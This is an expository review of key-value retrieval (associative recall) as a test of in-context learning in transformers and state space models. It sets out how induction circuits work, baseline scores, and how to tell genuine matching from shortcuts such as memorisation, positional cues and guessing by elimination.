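# Key-value retrieval as a test of in-context learning: telling genuine matching from shortcuts

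## The task and what counts as matching

Key-value retrieval is a test for language models and other models that process sequences. The prompt lists arbitrary pairs, each a key followed by its value, and ends by repeating one of the keys as a query. The correct answer is that key's value. Machine-learning researchers mostly call the test associative recall. They use it to study in-context learning, which is a model's ability to learn from its input and apply what it learned at once, without any change to its weights (the numbers adjusted during training).

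A small example, with four pairs, comes from Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*:

`A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C → 3`

The letters are keys and the digits are values. The query is the last C, and the correct answer is 3 because 3 follows C earlier in the prompt. The pairs A 2, F 9 and D 1 are distractors. The model receives the prompt as nine tokens, the units into which it splits text, and must predict the tenth.

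Keys normally differ within a prompt, since otherwise there is no single answer. If a symbol can recur, the task needs a rule for which occurrence counts. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) uses the most recent earlier one. Keys and values can share one set of symbols or come from two separate sets. Arora and colleagues keep them separate, with 8,192 symbols in all, 32 pairs per prompt and a divider token before the query. They train their models only on the answer, which makes sense because the rest of the prompt is random and can't be predicted. A multi-query version of the task, MQAR, includes queries for several keys in one sequence.

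The arbitrary pairs are meant to separate in-context learning from in-weights learning, where training stores an association in the model's weights. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) draw this contrast in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. In ordinary text, both can produce the same continuation. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, give the example of a text that mentions "Granny Susie" and later breaks off after "I love Granny". A model may continue with "Susie" because its weights link the two words, or because it found the earlier "Granny" and copied the next word. With random pairs, C may go with 3 in one prompt and 8 in the next, so a fixed link between C and a digit won't reliably give the right answer.

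Genuine matching means comparing the query with the keys in the current prompt and returning the value paired with the key that agrees with it. A shortcut is any other strategy that scores well on the prompts a researcher trains or tests with.

Under this definition, if a model matches on the worked prompt, changing the 3 to a 7 changes its answer to 7. Changing the 9 to an 8 or shuffling the four pairs doesn't affect the answer. Swapping the letters C and F in the list, with C still as the query, changes the answer to 9. The definition covers what the model computes, not which layers or other parts of the network compute it, and the best-known mechanism for matching is one of several ways to meet it.

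### The induction circuit

That mechanism is the induction circuit, and it belongs to transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers at every token position and updates these vectors layer by layer. The update that matters for retrieval is attention. An attention head, working at one position, spreads a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, then copies in a blend of what they hold, in proportion to the weights. (A head's internal vectors also go by the names query, key and value. They are not the task's tokens.)

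The circuit uses one head in an earlier layer and one in a later layer. They produce the following trace on the worked prompt.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | 2 | C | 3 | F | 9 | D | 1 | C |
| Mark from the earlier head | – | A | 2 | C | 3 | F | 9 | D | 1 |

The earlier head, which researchers call a previous-token head, marks each position by attending to the position just before it and copying that token's identity across. The vector at position 4 therefore holds both the token 3 and a mark for C. The later head does the lookup by comparing the current token at position 9, C, with these marks. Only position 4 has the mark C, so the head attends there and copies that position's own token, 3, to the output.

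The lookup compares C with the marks, not the tokens. Comparing C with the tokens would lead to position 3, which holds the letter C but no information about the digit after it. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe the later head, the induction head proper, as attending to tokens based on what came before them. They define such a head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed the current one the last time the current one appeared (prefix matching), and raise the probability of that token as the output (copying). They also stress that the rule is the same whatever the two symbols are, so they call it an algorithm rather than a memorised table of which token tends to follow which.

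Muşat and colleagues showed that this takes little machinery. They trained a transformer with two single-head attention layers on item-label pairs, and the marking and lookup steps were visible in its weight matrices. They then simplified the model further and proved that, if all weights start at zero, training can move them in only 19 independent directions. The weights moved far in three of these directions. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the query attend to the label whose item matches, and the third passes that label to the output. When the researchers let the weights change only in these three directions, the model learned in much the same way, if anything slightly faster.

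Matching takes two attention steps because, before any marking, the 3 at position 4 and the C at position 9 have nothing in common that attention could use to connect them. A single layer can find the earlier C or read the digits, but it cannot choose a digit by the letter beside it.

Sanford and colleagues prove this using a two-person communication problem. Alice holds n bits, and Bob holds a number i and wants Alice's i-th bit. If only Alice may send a message, and only one, it must be at least n bits long because she doesn't know which bit he wants. The problem can be written as a retrieval prompt with n pairs. Alice's bits are the values, Bob writes a question mark as the i-th key and a 0 as every other key, and a final question mark is the query. Suppose a one-layer transformer solves every such prompt. Its attention output at the query is a weighted average over all positions, and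 in a single layer the weight on a value depends on that value, its position and the query, but not on the key next to it. Alice can therefore compute her share of the average without knowing i. For each head, she sends Bob one rounded vector and one normalising constant, and he adds his own share and reads off the answer. With h heads, vectors of m numbers and p bits of precision, the length of her message is proportional to hmp. Since the message must be at least n bits long, hmp must grow at least in proportion to n.

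A two-layer model needs only a fixed number of heads and a fixed vector size, though its precision has to grow with the logarithm of the prompt's length. The gap between one-layer and two-layer models is exponential. But the theorem is about growth, so it does not rule out a wide one-layer model that handles, say, 32 pairs. Such a model could pack all 32 values and their positions into its vectors and pick out the right one afterwards, but it would have to get bigger to keep doing this as prompts get longer.

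Keys in real text often span several tokens, in which case the circuit has to compare the last k tokens instead of only the last one. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can still represent the induction rule for any k.

Evidence suggests that a model can match without containing this circuit. Mamba is a state space model, which carries a fixed-size running summary through the prompt, whereas a transformer looks back over the whole prompt. In experiments by Arora and colleagues, Mamba gave the correct answer an average probability of 90.3%, and tests that intervened inside the models showed that it did both the associating and the retrieving within one layer. Some transformers may also match without the circuit. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers set the output of every induction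 head they had identified to zero. On synthetic token sequences, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters dropped to chance, while a model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. The larger model may have had another way of matching, the search may have missed some induction heads, or the model may have used a shortcut, and the ablation alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.

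Gonon and colleagues point out that when the possible keys form a small fixed set, a model can memorise the set and run the circuit only for its members. The model does compare and copy on those keys, so it matches by the definition above, but it has no general ability to match. Showing that a given answer came from matching therefore doesn't establish how widely the model can match.

### Three reference levels

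To interpret a score, we need to know what strategies other than matching would score. Researchers report accuracy, the share of prompts answered correctly, and cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct value, measured in nats. Let V be the number of possible values and n the number of pairs in a prompt, and suppose that the values within a prompt all differ.

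| Strategy | Accuracy | Loss | Accuracy at V = 4,096, n = 32 | Loss at V = 4,096, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing over all V values | 1/V | ln V | 0.02% | 8.32 nats |
| Guessing among the n values in the prompt | 1/n | ln n | 3.1% | 3.47 nats |
| Matching | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 nats |

The numbers roughly match the set-up of Arora and colleagues, if half of its symbols were values. A model that has learned only which symbols can be values minimizes its loss by spreading its probability evenly over all 4,096, which gives a loss of −ln(1/4,096) = 8.32. A model that also identifies the 32 values in the prompt, but not which key each belongs to, spreads its probability evenly over those 32 and reaches a loss of 3.47. On the worked prompt, with ten digits and four pairs, the corresponding losses are 2.30 and 1.39.

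People overlook the middle row, where the loss falls from 8.32 to 3.47 nats, 58% of the possible reduction, and accuracy rises 128-fold without any comparison between query and key. A drop of more than half in the loss curve may therefore be no evidence of matching.

During training, models can pass through a stage of guessing between the labels in the prompt. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained small transformers on prompts with two image-label pairs and a query image, with five possible labels. Guessing among all five would give 20% accuracy. The models plateaued at about 50% accuracy and a loss of ln 2 (0.69 nats), as expected from guessing evenly between the two labels in the prompt. Then the loss dropped suddenly to nearly zero, accuracy reached 99.99%, and induction heads formed at the same time. On the plateau, the models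 tended to give both labels equal weight. Putting nearly all the weight on one of them at random would also have given 50% accuracy, but with a much higher loss.

It is useful to report both accuracy and loss, especially for scores that fall between the levels, because models that do quite different things can have nearly the same accuracy. With n = 32, for example, one model might narrow the answer to two candidates on every prompt, which gives an accuracy of about 50% and a loss of 0.69 nats. Another might match perfectly on half of the prompts and guess among the 32 values on the rest, which gives an accuracy of 52% and a loss of 1.73 nats.

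### Where the task comes from

The task is older than the transformer. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves et al., 2014) introduced it as associative recall, to test whether a network with a separate, writable memory could follow a pointer from one piece of data to another. The network saw a list of items, each made of three random six-bit vectors, then one of those items again as the query, and had to produce the next item in the list. The items were not divided into keys and values. With the external memory, the network reached almost zero error within about 30,000 training episodes. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network of the time, had not reached that level after a million.

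Graves and colleagues also inferred, from the reads and writes to memory, how their Neural Turing Machine did the task. It stored a compressed version of each item, compressed the query in the same way, found the location whose contents matched, and then moved one location along to reach the value. This is matching by any reasonable standard. A transformer's induction circuit doesn't need the last step, because it marks each value with its key in advance and the lookup lands directly on the value.

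The next models tested were fast-weight networks, which have a second set of weights that changes while the network reads its input and acts as a kind of scratch memory. In *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016) gave the task its letter-and-digit form, with strings such as c9k8j3f1??c and the answer 9, and used it to measure how much such a memory helps a small recurrent network. With 20 recurrent units, the fast-weight network got 1.81% of the test strings wrong, while three networks without fast weights got 60% to 62% wrong. With 100 units, every network was nearly perfect.

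The example strings in Ba and colleagues' paper have four pairs, and a digit may occur more than once. If all the test strings were like these, a network that always returned the most common digit in the string would be wrong 61.7% of the time. The failing networks' error rates match this figure. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that those networks had learned which digits were present and little about which letter each belonged to.

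Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, trace the idea of such weights back to the early 1980s and date the first network that learned by gradient descent to program them to 1991. They use key-value retrieval to measure how much the memory can hold. Their account shows matching as plain algebra. Let **k** and **v** be the vectors for a key and its value. The memory is a matrix W, the sum of the outer products **v** ⊗ **k** over all pairs, and reading it with a query vector **q** gives

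W**q** = Σ **v**ⱼ (**k**ⱼ · **q**).

Each value is weighted by the similarity between its key and the query. If the key vectors are orthogonal and of unit length, and **q** equals the vector for C, every term is zero except the one for 3. But a space of d dimensions can hold only d orthogonal vectors, so with more than d pairs, some values must mix during retrieval. In the experiment, a linear-attention memory with 64 dimensions began to make errors at about 60 pairs. A second experiment assigned new values to old keys partway through the sequence and asked for the latest one. A memory that only adds values fails this test, which Schlag and colleagues used to argue for an update rule that first removes the old value.

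Olsson and colleagues shifted the focus to language models. They used repeated random sequences, a task closely related to key-value retrieval, to identify induction heads, and then asked whether these heads account for in-context learning in general. They measured in-context learning broadly, by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Their evidence came from 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. They call this evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mostly correlational for large models. They describe their hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning as preliminary.

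Two 2023 papers set the pattern for much of the later use. Simran Arora and colleagues, in *Zoology*, used the multi-query version, MQAR, to compare attention with more efficient architectures meant to replace it. This comparison remained in use, and *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) calls associative recall a standard benchmark and an important differentiator between attention-based and recurrent models. Liu and colleagues, in *Lost in the Middle*, used key-value retrieval to test released language models. They wrote the pairs as an object in JSON, a common text format for data, with long random identifiers as keys and values. They then varied the position of the queried pair to see whether models can use information equally well from anywhere in a long input.

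Most of these uses need only the score. If the question is which of two architectures retrieves better, it may not matter how either does it. It does matter if the question is whether a model matches, because a high score shows that the correct answer was available to the model, in the prompt or in the weights, but doesn't show how the model found it. In the worked prompt, a model could reach 3 by comparing C with the four keys. It could also give the answer without reading the pairs, if it had seen C 3 often enough in training. It could always return the second value in the list, or it could have learned to number the letters, since C is the third letter of the alphabet.

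## Ruling out memory: new pairings and unseen symbols

Researchers redraw the pairing for every prompt so that a model can't answer from memory. If the key C is equally likely to go with any of the V possible values, a model that relies on links stored in its weights can do no better than 1/V accuracy, or one in ten for the digits in the worked prompt.

Drawing new pairings at random for each sequence prevents a model from answering from memory, even when the individual pairs have appeared before. Twenty-six letters and ten digits make only 260 pairs, all of which soon appear in training. This repetition is harmless as long as each letter appears equally often with every digit, with C 3, for example, no more common than C 8.

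*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) also tests models after training, using a rebinding control. The control reassigns the values in a prompt so that no key keeps its original value, then counts how often the model still gives the original one. A matching model gives the new value, so its score on the old one falls to the guessing level. The score stays high if the model answers from memory or picks a value that stands out regardless of its key. The score could also fall because the change confused the model, so it makes sense to count how often the model gives the new value too.

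### Four levels of novelty

When researchers report that a model handles new inputs, they may mean any of four things.

| What is new in the test | Example | What a pass rules out | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Familiar pairs in a new selection or order | Recall of whole prompts | A stored value for each key |
| The pairing | C goes with 3 in one prompt and 8 in the next | A stored value for each key | Matching that works only within familiar groups of keys |
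| The combination of keys | A and N in one prompt, though training never put them together | Matching that works only within familiar groups of keys | Matching that works only for trained symbols |
| The symbols | A key or value that training never used | Matching that works only for trained symbols | Shortcuts that ignore what the symbols are, such as a preference for one position |

Testing a model on new prompts does almost nothing to rule out memory. With 4,096 keys, 4,096 values and 32 pairs, there are more than 10²³⁰ possible prompts, so practically every test prompt is new, and a model with a fixed dictionary in its weights would still pass.

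It is easy to overlook which keys appear together in a prompt. Suppose each training prompt takes its keys from either A to M or N to Z, never both. The model can then give A and N the same internal vector, since it never has to tell them apart. Sharing vectors also helps a small model. A 13-dimensional fast-weight memory, of the kind that Schlag and colleagues analysed, has room for 26 letters only if they share vectors. Such a model would score perfectly on new pairings that kept the two groups of letters separate, but would confuse the values of A and N when both appeared in one prompt.

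### A partly fixed dictionary

Sometimes a pairing is only partly random. For example, C might go with 3 in 90% of prompts and with some other digit in the rest. A model that has memorised C 3 gets 90% of these queries right, which looks like good retrieval with occasional errors. Memory and matching give different answers only in the other 10% of prompts, so only those can be used to distinguish them.

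In *On the Importance of Gating*, Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a mixture of this kind. They fixed a dictionary of 10,000 pairs, in which each key and each value is a string of eight tokens from an alphabet of 64. In each training prompt, they listed between 1 and 512 pairs from the dictionary, after perturbing each value token with probability 0.1. The correct answer is the value as it appears in the prompt, including any perturbations.

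If every perturbation changes the token, a pure memoriser, which has stored the dictionary and ignores the prompt, gets 90% of the tokens right. It gets a whole value right only if all eight tokens stayed the same, which has probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. (If a perturbation can redraw the token it replaces, the figures rise slightly, to 90.2% and 43.6%.) Its loss is also far below chance level. Guessing among 64 tokens gives a loss of 4.16 nats per token, and memorising the dictionary reduces this to 0.74 nats, 82% of the way to zero, without using the pairs in the prompt.

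A memoriser and a matcher both score 100% on the 43% of values that stayed intact. On the other 57%, the memoriser scores 0% and the matcher still scores 100%. Scoring the two groups separately therefore shows how far a model relies on memory. An overall score doesn't show which group the errors are in. For example, 72% would fit a model that reads the prompt for half of the queries and answers the rest from memory.

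### Why a capable model may stay with memory

Tong and colleagues investigated why state space models, such as Mamba, lag behind transformers at retrieval. At each step, these models use a gate to scale down their running summary of the prompt before adding the next token. Early pairs fade quickly when gating is strong and hardly at all when it is weak. The researchers suspected that in many cases strong gating steers training towards memorising even though the summary has enough room, whereas the usual explanation for the lag is that the summary is too small.

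They worked this out for a simplified model and a simplified task with P items, each of which has a usual label of +1 or −1. In any given prompt the label flips with probability ε. Let α be the fraction of the queried pair's signal that survives until the query arrives. The model can improve by learning one weight for the label that it carries over from the prompt (retrieval), or by learning a weight for each item that encodes the item's usual label (memory). At the start of training, the ratio of retrieval's growth to memory's growth is

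Pα² / ((1 − 2ε)(1 + α)²).

P appears because every training example improves the retrieval weight, while an item's own weight improves only when that item is the query, once in P examples. The α is squared because a faded signal slows the learning of the retrieval weight and also contributes less to the output. The term 1 − 2ε measures how reliable the usual label is. When a pairing is freshly drawn, the label is a coin flip, so ε is 1/2, the term is zero, and training does not strengthen memory.

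With 32 items and ε = 0.1, memory and retrieval start out even when α is about 0.19. If less than that survives to the query, memory starts ahead. In theory, retrieval catches up after a time proportional to 1/(α log(1/α)), with α at its starting value. But α shrinks exponentially with the distance between pair and query, so catching up can take longer than any practical training run.

The experiment on the 10,000-pair dictionary agreed with the theory. Tong and colleagues trained 24-layer Mamba-2 models and tested them on the first tenth of the keys in each list, so in the longest prompts thousands of tokens separated a pair from its query. With Mamba-2's default gating, the model was still only memorising after 100,000 training steps. With weaker initial gating, the same architecture reached essentially perfect accuracy, and it did so sooner the weaker the gating was. A model that scores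 no better than a memoriser is therefore poor evidence that its architecture lacks the capacity to match.

Weak gating causes errors on long lists because the summary keeps every distractor along with the correct pair. For random key vectors of d dimensions and a list of ℓ pairs, the simplified model's error rate without any fading approaches Φ(−√(d/(ℓ − 1))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 128 dimensions, the rate is 2.3% for 33 pairs and 36% for 1,024 pairs, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Strong gating removes distant distractors, but it also removes the answer when the answer is distant.

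To test this, the researchers trained models on lists of up to 512 pairs and tested them on lists of up to 2,048, querying only pairs in the last tenth of each list. Models with stronger gating performed better on the longer lists. That advantage depends on the position of the queried pairs, and the theory does not predict it for pairs near the beginning.

Another task used lists of simple if-then rules, each with a random four-digit name, and the model had to name a rule that led towards a given goal. Most names stayed the same throughout training. The researchers measured memory by leaving the correct rule out of the list and counting how often the model named it anyway, and measured reading by including the rule under a new name. Strongly gated models kept naming absent rules for longer and were slower to pick up new names, while models with very weak gating never fully learned the fixed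 names.

The same pattern appeared, in a milder form, in Mamba models with 1.5 billion parameters that had to choose a software tool from a list. When Tong and colleagues weakened the gates before fine-tuning, the models scored moderately better and less often called a tool that wasn't on the list. We would expect a model that answers from memory to call missing tools, though a model may also invent a name. Gating made no visible difference on longer lists of tools within the range they tested.

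### How varied training data favours matching

A larger P in the ratio above favours retrieval. More generally, the more associations there are to store, the less storing each one helps, and reading the prompt becomes the better strategy.

The idea that training data decide the matter appears in earlier work on in-context classification, in which a model sees labelled examples and then labels a new one. Chan and colleagues put the claim in the title of their 2022 paper, *Data distributional properties drive emergent in-context learning in transformers*. Gautam Reddy followed in 2023 with *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning in an in-context classification task*, and *Dual Process Learning* (2024) uses his definitions of in-weights and in-context learning. In *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025), Niu, Dutta and colleagues count Chan and colleagues among those who attribute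 in-context learning mainly to long-tailed data, in which many items are rare. This fits the argument from P, since a model has few chances to memorize a rare item.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, measured where the shift happens. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which each symbol is drawn from a table of probabilities that depend only on the symbol before it. All the training sequences came from K fixed tables over ten symbols. A model can predict the next symbol by finding earlier occurrences of the current one and counting what followed them. The induction circuit does this, and it works for any table. The model can also identify which of the K tables produced the sequence and recall that table's probabilities from its weights.

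A model can read the prompt and still answer from memory, by using the prompt to identify a table it has memorised. Suppose a researcher redraws the pairing for each prompt, but only from a pool of 100 fixed dictionaries. On the worked prompt, the distractors A 2, F 9 and D 1 would usually be enough to identify the dictionary, because each pair appears in only about one dictionary in ten. The model could then recall what C goes with in that dictionary and answer 3 without comparing the query with any key. It would pass every test that drew on the same pool but fail on a dictionary from outside it.

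When K was small, Gibson and colleagues found that their models memorised the tables and did badly on sequences from new ones. At a K of about 94, some training runs formed an induction circuit early and others had still not formed one after 50,000 steps, although the runs differed only in their random seed. Above this threshold, the circuit appeared abruptly and the models predicted new tables as well as the sequence allowed.

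For values of K between 94 and roughly 7,000, this success was temporary. With more training, the models gradually went back to memorising, and their predictions for new tables got worse even as their training loss kept falling. Above 7,000, the researchers expect the models to keep using the induction circuit permanently. They extrapolated this threshold from how long the return to memorising took at smaller K. Extrapolating from the share of tables that the models memorised gives about 5,000 instead.

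They attribute the lower threshold to a race between learning the induction circuit and memorising the tables. Slowing only the circuit's learning roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by telling the model which table was in use raised it about tenfold. They attribute the upper threshold to capacity, since the model can't reliably store and recall more tables than that. Both thresholds were measured in small models on ten-symbol chains, and there is no reason to expect the same values for key-value retrieval.

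Whether further training favours memory or retrieval depends on which does better in the end. In the gating study, perturbations cap a memoriser at 43% on the partly fixed dictionary, so memory gave way to retrieval. With a modest number of Markov chains, recalling the exact table beats estimating it from a limited sequence, so retrieval could give way to memory. In a key-value task, fresh pairings limit a memoriser to guessing, which should prevent this drift towards memory. The protection is weaker if the pairings come from a finite pool, so it is worth testing the model on pairings from outside the pool, both at its best point and at the end of training.

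### Keys the model has never seen

Testing a model on new pairings doesn't show whether it can match symbols that it never had to match in training. One way to test this is to hold back some keys during training and compare the model's scores on seen and unseen keys. A small difference is a sign of general matching only if the model can do the task at all.

In *Variational Linear Attention*, Pandey and Singh (2026) propose VLA, a memory related to the fast-weight memories described earlier, and compare it with softmax attention (the ordinary attention of transformers) and other baselines. They trained the models on keys from one half of a 128-token vocabulary and tested them on keys from the other half. The table gives accuracy, with the level for guessing among the values in the prompt added for comparison.

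| Pairs | Guessing (1/n) | Softmax, seen keys | Softmax, unseen keys | VLA, seen keys | VLA, unseen keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.146 | 0.144 | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.094 | 0.085 | 1.000 | 0.782 |
| 24 | 0.042 | 0.070 | 0.062 | 0.999 | 0.687 |

With 8 pairs, softmax attention scores 0.146 on keys it trained on, close to the 1/8 it would get by picking one of the eight values at random. It had hardly learned to match, so its accuracy had little room to fall on unseen keys. The difference between the two scores therefore makes softmax attention appear to generalise almost perfectly, and better than VLA. Pandey and Singh point this out in a note to their results, but the random baseline they print is 1/128, the rate for guessing among all tokens, which makes 0.146 look like a modest but real success.

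The low score is probably due more to the training than to the architecture. Morrill and Zemel (2026) write in *DeltaNet-PC* that transformers solve verbatim recall easily, and the two-layer transformers of Muşat and colleagues learned the induction circuit. Each model in the table had a single run of only 1,000 steps. The figures for another baseline, DeltaNet, are even harder to use, because with 8 pairs it scores 0.104 in this comparison and 0.965 elsewhere in the same paper, with the same seed and number of steps.

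With 24 pairs, VLA gets 69% of unseen keys right, where guessing would give 4%, so it must be matching many keys that it never trained on. Its accuracy is still 31 points lower than on seen keys, and the gap grows with the number of pairs. Perhaps VLA learned to compare its training keys but only partly learned to compare keys in general. Or its comparison may be sound, but the model may represent the new keys poorly before comparing them.

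### When a working matcher fails

A language model receives each symbol as an embedding, a vector from a table with one row per symbol. Training tunes the rows of the symbols it uses. The row of a symbol that never occurs in training is not tuned this way, and the values it ends up with can invalidate the test.

*To See the Unseen* (2026) reports that the embeddings of unseen symbols collapse to nearly the same vector during training. The models in this work use the same embedding table to read symbols and to score outputs. A plausible reason is that training lowers the output scores of all symbols that are never the right answer, which pushes their rows in much the same direction.

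If a perfect matcher is given four pairs whose keys are all unseen, and the four key vectors have become identical, the query matches every key equally well and the lookup returns an even blend of the four values. Accuracy is then 25% and the loss is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, the same as for guessing among the values in the prompt, so the score alone cannot distinguish this model from one that never learned to match.

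VLA also shares one table between input and output, so part of its loss on unseen keys may have this cause. That would fit with the loss growing with the number of pairs, since each added key is another one the model could confuse. One test would be to put a single unseen key among familiar ones. If a model retrieves the value of a single new key but mixes up several new keys, the embeddings are the more likely cause. An even simpler test, which needs no prompts, is to measure how similar the embeddings of unseen keys are to one another.

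*To See the Unseen* gets reliable results on unseen symbols by combining an architecture with a built-in ability to copy, a wide variety of training symbols, and embeddings that are either frozen or periodically reset to fresh values. Copying matters more for unseen values than for unseen keys, because the model has to produce a new value but only compare a new key. Earlier work had found that transformers fail to produce unseen tokens even when they can reason with them. An experiment that changes keys and values together can't separate the ability to compare new keys from the ability to produce new values.

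*Dual Process Learning* avoids untrained embedding rows by replacing embeddings with random vectors at test time. If a model still completes the task, the paper calls its in-context learning structural, meaning that it doesn't depend on what the embeddings contain. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the keys stay distinct and collapsed embeddings are a less likely explanation for failure. The test is still demanding because the vectors may be unlike anything the model has processed before.

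Another solution is to use keys that don't need a row in an embedding table. Morrill and Zemel used images of handwritten characters as keys and images of digits as values, then tested their memory model on characters unseen in training. With 128 pairs, its accuracy was 99.99%. The same trained encoder processes all the images, so it can turn a new character into a usable vector. Key-based lookup is built into the model's update rule, so training mainly had to produce an encoding that distinguishes different characters.

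Untrained embeddings are the extreme case of a problem that ordinary language models have with rare words. *Dual Process Learning* points out that a rare token's embedding lies somewhere between a fully trained one and a random vector. Niu and colleagues found that Pythia, a family of openly available language models, can continue patterns of random tokens that it is unlikely to have memorised, but does worse when the tokens are rare. They take this as evidence against Olsson and colleagues' view that the models run an algorithm that works the same way whatever the symbols are. The result would also be consistent with a sound matching procedure that receives poorly trained vectors for rare tokens.

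## Guessing from position, frequency and other cues in the prompt

A model that can't answer from memory may still use the prompt to answer without comparing any keys. For example, if the queried key is usually in the second pair, a model that always returns the second value will score well however the keys and values are paired, even if the symbols never occurred in training.

Such a rule's score depends on how researchers build the prompts. The table gives examples for lists of up to eight pairs, where guessing among eight different values scores 12.5%. Each remedy lowers the shortcut's score to 12.5%.

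| Shortcut | Flaw in the prompts | Score | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the last value | Half of the queries ask for the last pair | 50% | Query every position equally often |
| Copy the token a fixed distance back | The answer is always that far from the query | 100% | Vary the distance |
| Return the most common value | There are only two values, assigned by coin flip | 64% | Make all the values different |
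| Return the value with a marker | Only the queried pair carries a marker | 100% | Draw queried pairs and distractors from the same distribution |
| Return any value that isn't blank | Two places hold pairs and six are blank | 50% | Fill the six blanks with random pairs |

The 64% comes from the uneven split that coin flips usually produce. On average, the more common value appears in 5.1 of the eight pairs, so always returning it answers 64% of queries correctly. If a task needs exactly two values, the researcher can use each one four times. The rule then scores 50%, the same as guessing between the two values.

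A fixed distance between answer and query is especially easy for models built from convolutions to exploit, because they combine tokens using filters that don't depend on the input. Such a filter can copy the token at that distance whatever the symbols are. *Zoology* (2023) criticises earlier recall tests for having only one query per example, which doesn't test whether an architecture can handle several distances. This was one motive for the multi-query version, MQAR.

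A marker can be a statistical difference rather than a visible symbol. Gonon and colleagues give the example of a regression task by Marion and colleagues, in which one vector in a sequence determines the answer and has a different mean from the others. This mean is the same in every prompt, so a model can learn to detect it and doesn't need to compare the vector with a query.

Random filler can repeat the queried key, which gives the query two matches and makes the correct answer ambiguous. And if all the pairs are at the start of the prompt, replacing the blanks after them with random symbols does little to hide where the pairs are.

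Even with balanced positions, a model that always returns the last value and one that guesses at random both score 12.5% overall. Accuracy by position distinguishes them, because the first model gets every query for the last pair right and all the others wrong. This breakdown is also useful for released language models, whose accuracy often varies with the position of the queried pair.

### Eliminating values that have already appeared

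Asking several queries in one prompt creates another shortcut. Suppose a prompt lists eight pairs with eight different values, asks for each key once, and shows the correct answer after each query. A model that ignores the keys has eight values to choose from at the first query. At the second, it can rule out the value just shown and choose among seven. By the last query only one value remains, so the model is certain to be right. Earlier wrong guesses don't affect this, because the prompt shows the correct answers whatever the model predicted.

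With k values left, a guess is right with probability 1/k. The average accuracy over n queries is therefore

(1/n) × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/2 + 1) = Hₙ/n,

where Hₙ is the n-th harmonic number, the sum of 1/k for k from 1 to n. For eight pairs, H₈ is 2.72 and the accuracy is 34%, compared with 12.5% for blind guessing. The average loss falls from ln 8, or 2.08 nats, to ln(8!)/8, or 1.33 nats. Elimination does involve a comparison, but it compares the listed values with earlier answers and never compares the query with the keys.

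| Pairs (n) | Blind guessing (1/n) | Elimination (Hₙ/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 52% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 34% |
| 16 | 6.3% | 21% |
| 32 | 3.1% | 13% |
| 64 | 1.6% | 7.4% |

*Memory by Design* (2026) uses these pair counts with the MQAR generator from *Zoology* and 8,192 symbols, and reports accuracy separately for each setting. This is helpful because a score of 20% would be below blind guessing for four pairs but well above elimination for 64.

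Elimination only works if earlier answers stay in the input, and descriptions of MQAR differ on whether they do. In *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba* (2024), the standard version puts all the pairs before the queries, and the output depends on the padding, the pairs and the query. As described, the input contains no earlier answers, so the model can't eliminate anything. *ZeroS* (2026) allows queries anywhere in the sequence. Whenever a token repeats an earlier key, the correct output is the token that followed that key before. This rule determines the target but not the next input token, which could be the answer or something unrelated.

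A model can read tokens that it doesn't have to predict, so elimination may be possible even when the loss is computed only at the queries, as in *Memory by Design*. The sequence length doesn't show whether it is possible either. In the largest setting, 64 pairs take up 128 of the 256 tokens. If each key is queried once, that leaves exactly two tokens per query, which could hold the query and either its answer or a filler token. Readers therefore can't tell from the name MQAR alone whether elimination is possible. The easiest way to check is to print an input sequence and look at what follows each query.

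If earlier answers are visible, a researcher can prevent guessing by elimination by replacing them with filler, or by drawing each query independently so that keys can repeat and earlier answers give no clue to the next one. Querying only some of the keys makes elimination less effective. With m queries for n pairs, guessing by elimination has an average accuracy of (Hₙ − Hₙ₋ₘ)/m, which is 16% for four queries and eight pairs. In a finished experiment, breaking accuracy down by query number is enough to detect elimination. The accuracy of a model that eliminates rises from 12.5% on the first of eight queries to 100% on the last, while a model that matches keys does equally well on all of them.

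### Matching only part of a key

If keys consist of several tokens, a model may compare only one or two of them and still score well. Suppose a list has 512 pairs whose keys are random strings of eight tokens from an alphabet of 64, much like the longest lists in the gating study described earlier. A model that compares only the first token of each key, and picks at random among the matches, gets 12.5% right. Comparing two tokens gets 94% right and comparing three gets 99.9%, so a model could score almost perfectly on these prompts while ignoring five of the eight tokens.

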